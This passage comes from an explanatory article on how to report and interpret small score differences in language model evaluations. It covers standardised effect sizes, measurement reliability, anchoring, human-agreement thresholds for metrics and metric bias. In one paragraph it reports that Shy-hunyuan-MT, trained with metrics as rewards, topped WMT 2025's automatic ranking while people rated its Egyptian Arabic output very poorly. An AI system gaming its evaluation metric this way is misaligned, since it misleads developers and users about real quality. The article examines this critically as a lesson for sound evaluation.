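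The AUROC depends on what the evaluator counts as one observation. It is 0.52 for single answers. If the evaluator instead ran all 400 prompts many times and compared the averages, A's run would beat B's about 99% of the time. This assumes that A's true lead on these prompts is 1.5 points and that randomness in the answers accounts for 150 of the 225 units of variance, as before. The safety audit by Gautam and colleagues also compared whole runs, so its near-perfect AUROCs don't mean that almost every safe answer outscored almost every unsafe one.

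Sälevä and colleagues use "effect size" in another sense, to mean a difference divided by its standard error. For A's lead, that would be 2.0. If the developer used 40,000 prompts and the lead stayed the same, it would rise to 20, but Cohen's *d* would not change.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as a rough guide for research on people. These labels don't carry over to language models, because an evaluator chooses the prompts and so largely determines how much the scores vary, whereas a psychologist has to accept the variation in the population being studied. If the developer added some very easy and some very hard prompts, the standard deviation of each model's scores might rise from 20 to 30. The same 1.5-point lead would then have a *d* of 0.05 instead of 0.075. The labels can also conflict. Cohen's guide calls an eta-squared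 of 0.01 small, so the partial figure in the table just about qualifies as a small effect, while the *d* of 0.075 is less than half the 0.2 he called small.

A serious problem can also produce a low *d*. If A and B tied on 392 prompts and B scored 75 points lower on the other eight, the paired *d* would be only 0.14. A would score higher on just 2% of prompts, rather than the 56% that a normal distribution would imply. If those eight answers were dangerous, a service that used B to answer a million similar questions a month would give about 20,000 dangerous answers each month.

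### Noise makes the effect look smaller

Random errors in grading tend to cancel out of the average lead, but they increase the spread that the lead is divided by. Unreliable measurement therefore shrinks a standardised effect:

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that isn't random error.

Random rater error can shrink standardised effects considerably. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, used repeated ratings of the same translations to estimate how much of the variation came from the raters. In WMT's 2019 data for translation into English, single ratings had a standard deviation of 28.8 on a 100-point scale, which would have been 19.3 without the raters' random errors. The reliability was therefore (19.3/28.8)², or 0.45, and any standardised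 effect would have looked about a third smaller than it was. A 3-point gap, wider than the range of scores among the top five Chinese–English systems that year, would have had an observed *d* of 0.10 and a true *d* of 0.16.

Two teams could measure the same 3-point gap and report quite different effect sizes because one had more careful raters. The same happens when one team averages several answers per prompt. In the running example, averaging five answers from each model would raise the paired *d* from 0.10 to 0.15, although neither model had improved. Evaluators should report the number of answers and ratings behind each score, or correct for reliability if they have graded some outputs more than once. The correction doesn't help with bias, because a judge that always rewards length is perfectly reliable in this sense.

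### Comparing the lead with a familiar gap

Few people have an intuition for a tenth of a standard deviation, so *anchoring* compares the lead with a gap they already understand. Suppose the same judge gives 57 points to an older model that everyone agrees is much worse than A. A leads the older model by 15 points and B by 1.5, so its lead over B is a tenth of a gap that users know from experience.

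The older model also makes A's lead over B easier to picture. If a random tenth of A's answers were replaced with answers from the older model, which is much worse, A's average score would fall by about 1.5 points, to the same level as B's. Some users would consider that change trivial and others would find it unacceptable.

Anchoring is also a quick test of sensitivity. If the judge's scores for A and the older model differed by only 2 points, a 1.5-point difference would be most of a gap that everyone recognises.

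However, a tenth of the points is a tenth of the quality only if the scale is roughly even. Data from Laban and colleagues show how an uneven scale can mislead. Ten teachers accepted or rejected quiz questions written by seven models. The researchers also scored the models with their own metric, the share of tests in which a model gave a good question a higher probability than a flawed one:

| Model | Questions that teachers accepted | Tests passed |
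|---|---|---|
| Distil-GPT2 | 33.4% | 44.9% |
| GPT2-med | 51.3% | 60.8% |
| MixQG-L | 68.4% | 70.9% |

From the weakest model to the strongest, the teachers' acceptance rate rises by 17.9 points and then 17.1, while the metric rises by 15.9 and then only 10.1. Someone who used the two weaker models as an anchor would estimate that MixQG-L was about 11 points more acceptable than GPT2-med, when the actual difference was 17. An anchor should therefore be as close as possible to the models under comparison, and using two or three anchors is safer than using one.

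The full length of a metric's scale is a poor guide to whether a difference matters, because many metrics use only a small part of it. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), nine systems' scores covered only about 3% to 6% of the scale on metrics that work without a reference translation. On one of these metrics, a version of MetricX with a scale from 0 to 25, all nine systems scored between 3.60 and 4.44. A difference of 0.2 is less than 1% of that scale but almost a quarter of the range the systems covered. The paper warns that small fluctuations can change rankings in such a narrow range. This is true only if the fluctuations are large compared with the range, so evaluators need to know both.

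Expressing A's lead as a share of the 15-point gap also doesn't make it more precise. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.03 to 2.97 points, so even if the gap were known exactly, the interval would run from 0.2% to about 20% of it.

### How often people agree with a score difference

With enough human ratings, researchers can work out how often people agree with a metric when it puts two systems a given distance apart. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, did this with 6,530 pairs of translation systems, using a large private collection of ratings in 94 languages. For each size of score difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and counted how often the human ratings favoured the same system as the metric. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results:

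$$f(x) = \frac{\varphi_1}{1+e^{-\varphi_2 x}}$$

Here $x$ is the score difference, $\varphi_1$ is the highest agreement the metric approaches as the difference grows, and $\varphi_2$ controls how quickly it gets there. These are some of the differences the curves give, with the two COMET metrics on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Agreement with people | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
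| 65% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 1.24 |
| 90% | Never | 3.05 | 0.94 | 1.99 |

In the table, a difference of 0.56 COMET-22 points is about as trustworthy as a difference of 2.34 BLEU points. *MT-Thresholds*, a free tool on PyPI, does this conversion and gives about 64% agreement for a difference of 1 BLEU point.

The averages combine two kinds of comparison with very different results. When one system was an improved version of the other, a lead of 2 BLEU points matched the human ratings about 90% of the time. When different teams had built the two systems, it matched only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Two versions of one system tend to word things similarly, so most of BLEU's bias toward particular wording cancels out. CometKiwi, a metric trained on human ratings, worked well for both kinds of pair.

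These figures are now mainly of historical interest because hardly any of the systems were language models. The metrics also agreed with people less on the newer systems. CometKiwi ordered 84.3% of pairs correctly in the 2019–2021 data and 74.5% in the 2022–2023 data. The curves could still be right if the newer systems were simply closer in quality, but they would be too optimistic if the metrics had become worse at judging them. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues also lacked the data to check whether a one-point BLEU gain means the same from 20 to 21 as from 60 to 61.

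They say they aim to find the score difference at which people notice, but they measure how often the average human rating favors the same system as the metric. With enough raters, the average could favor that system even if hardly any individual reader would notice the difference. High agreement is therefore good evidence about which system is better, but weaker evidence that the improvement is large enough to matter.

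Lavie and colleagues published thresholds for newer metrics in 2025, pooling 14 language pairs. For each metric, they estimated how large a gap has to be before there is an 80% chance that the human ratings also differ significantly. They did the same for the metric's own scores. The LLM judges worked from a prompt modelled on WMT's 0-to-100 human ratings:

| Metric | Gap at which human ratings usually differ significantly | Gap at which the metric's own scores usually do |
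|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| COMET-22 (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick as judge | 0.37 | 0.74 |

The COMET-22 threshold is 0.017, about three times the earlier figure of 0.0056 for 80% agreement on the same scale. This is partly because a significant difference in the human ratings is harder to reach than agreement about direction.

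The meaning of a 1.5-point lead in a translation test depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-4.1, the lead would usually be statistically significant, but it would be only a quarter of the score gap at which human ratings usually differ significantly. With DeepSeek V3, it would be most of that gap, and with Llama 4 Maverick, it would be four times that gap. Llama is also the only judge in the table whose scores require a larger gap to differ significantly than human ratings do. It can therefore act as an insensitive metric, showing no significant difference between two systems that people can tell apart.

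Lavie and colleagues insist that these thresholds should not replace significance tests or human evaluation. The thresholds also apply only to translation. For most open-ended tasks, nobody has rated enough pairs of models to build such a table, so anchors are often the best substitute.

### When only the metric's scores differ significantly

For most of the metrics in the table, many gaps between systems will be significant on the metric but not in the human ratings. Wei and Jia found the same in 1,324 pairs of translation systems from 2016 to 2019. Among the pairs with no significant difference in human ratings, more than half had a significant difference in BERTScore. The metric may have detected real differences in quality that were too small to reach significance with the number of human ratings collected. It may also have measured something other than quality very precisely.

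Wei and Jia explain that metrics have a statistical advantage because their scores vary far less than human ratings. Unbiased human ratings are right on average, but they vary so much that even error-free raters would need at least 10,000 ratings to detect a 1-point difference reliably. A metric, however, may be biased towards one system. Suppose two systems truly differ by 1 point and single human ratings have a standard deviation of 28.8. With 300 ratings per system, the average human rating puts the better system first 66% of the time, and with 5,000 it does so 96% of the time. Now take a metric with no random error, but with a bias towards one system or the other that varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 2 points. It puts the better system first 69% of the time, which is slightly more often than with 300 human ratings per system and much less often than with 5,000. Because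 the metric has no random error, a significance test on its scores would also find virtually every gap significant, including those where it puts the worse system first.

Significance alone therefore can't distinguish sensitivity from bias. Wei and Jia's other results show evidence of both. They estimated that BERTScore, which costs almost nothing to run, was as accurate as 600 human ratings per system. For one pair of systems, most metrics disagreed with WMT's human evaluation, and a second round of human ratings agreed with the metrics. But BERTScore still picked the wrong system in about 10% of pairs, and most of those errors (8.6 percentage points) came from bias that more test data would not remove. In summarisation, bias alone made the best metric wrong on 29% of pairs, and no metric came close to expert raters, however few ratings the experts gave.

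The 8.6% covers all pairs, including easy ones. Mistakes are probably more common among close pairs, where the human ratings are least likely to be significant. But Wei and Jia had to assume that the human ratings were unbiased, and many came from crowd workers. Freitag and colleagues found that metrics can agree with professional translators better than crowd workers do, so some of the apparent bias in BERTScore may have been bias in the raters. The best way to find out would be to collect many more expert ratings for a sample of the disputed pairs. If the metric is sensitive, the experts should agree with it much more than half the time.

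Metrics were clearly biased in some recent cases. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system whose developers had used two metrics as rewards in training, came first in WMT's 2025 automatic ranking for all but one language pair. For Egyptian Arabic, people gave it 3.2 points out of 100, while GPT-4.1, far below it in the automatic ranking, got 77.0. The likely reason is that many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. This case is extreme, and people ranked the system first or second in several other languages. But other systems are affected too. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics, COMET-22's average soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this *metric interference* and warn that it makes developers too optimistic about their own systems.

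A metric can also favour a system that nobody tuned on it. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2025) argues that a metric should treat all systems consistently as well as correlate with human judgements, and proposes a way to measure that consistency.

A small but statistically significant lead for A is more likely to reflect a real improvement if A is an update of B that writes in the same style, because most of the judge's stylistic preferences then cancel out. Bias is a much more likely explanation if the models come from different companies or if the developer trained A on the judge's scores.

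### What a report should include

Evaluators who report a small effect should start with the difference in points and its interval, the number of prompts, and how they chose the prompts. If they give a standardised effect, they should name the formula and state how many answers and ratings went into each score. They should also report how often each model won and how often the models tied, and describe the worst failures separately, because an average can hide them.

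Readers also need to know roughly how large a difference in quality one point represents. The report can show this with one or two anchors or, in translation, with published thresholds. It should name the judge and disclose whether either model's developer used that judge, or a related one, in training. The result is more convincing if a second metric of a different kind agrees with it.

Evaluators should decide before the test how large a difference would change their decision. Suppose A costs twice as much as B, and the developer has decided that only a lead of at least 5 points would justify the price. The whole interval lies below 5, so the developer can choose B even though A's lead is statistically significant. For the running example, with some invented details, the report might read:

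> A scored 1.5 points higher than B on 400 randomly chosen user questions (95% interval 0.03 to 2.97). The paired *d* was 0.10, with one answer per question and one grade per answer. A scored higher on 52% of questions, B on 44%, and they tied on 4%. The lead was similar in all eight subjects, and neither model gave a dangerous answer. The same judge scored A 15 points higher than last year's model. Neither developer used this judge in training. Nobody has yet compared A and B using human ratings.
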